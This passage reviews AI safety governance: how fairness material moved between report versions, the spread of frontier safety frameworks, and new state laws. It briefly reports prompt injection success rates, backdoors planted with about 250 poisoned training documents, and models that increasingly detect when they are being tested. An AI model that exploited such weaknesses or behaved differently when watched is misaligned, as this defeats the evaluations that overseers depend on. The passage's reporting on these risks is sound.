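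The Interim Report covered fairness in its own section, 5.4, in the chapter on mitigation. The final report moved this material to section 2.2.2, on bias. It still describes three families of methods, which correct the data before training, change the training itself, or adjust the outputs afterwards. It also keeps the mathematical result that a system may be unable to satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The move puts the problem and its remedies together, but someone who reads only the risk management chapter could miss them.

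### After January 2025

Companies soon made more use of the trigger approach. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier AI safety frameworks, which set out the tests and precautions a developer intends to apply as its models improve, and found that the number had more than doubled within the year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. These three companies acted without proof of danger, which brings the trigger approach closer to a requirement to show safety.

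Safeguards improved more slowly. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of prompt injection, which uses specially designed inputs to bypass a model's safeguards, had fallen over time. Attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, according to developers' figures. Attackers could also plant a hidden weakness in a model by inserting as few as 250 malicious documents into its training data. Testing also became harder, because by early 2026 models more often detected when they were being tested.

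Some of these practices are now law. California's SB 53 has required published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections since January 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents from 1 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes Illinois's law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.
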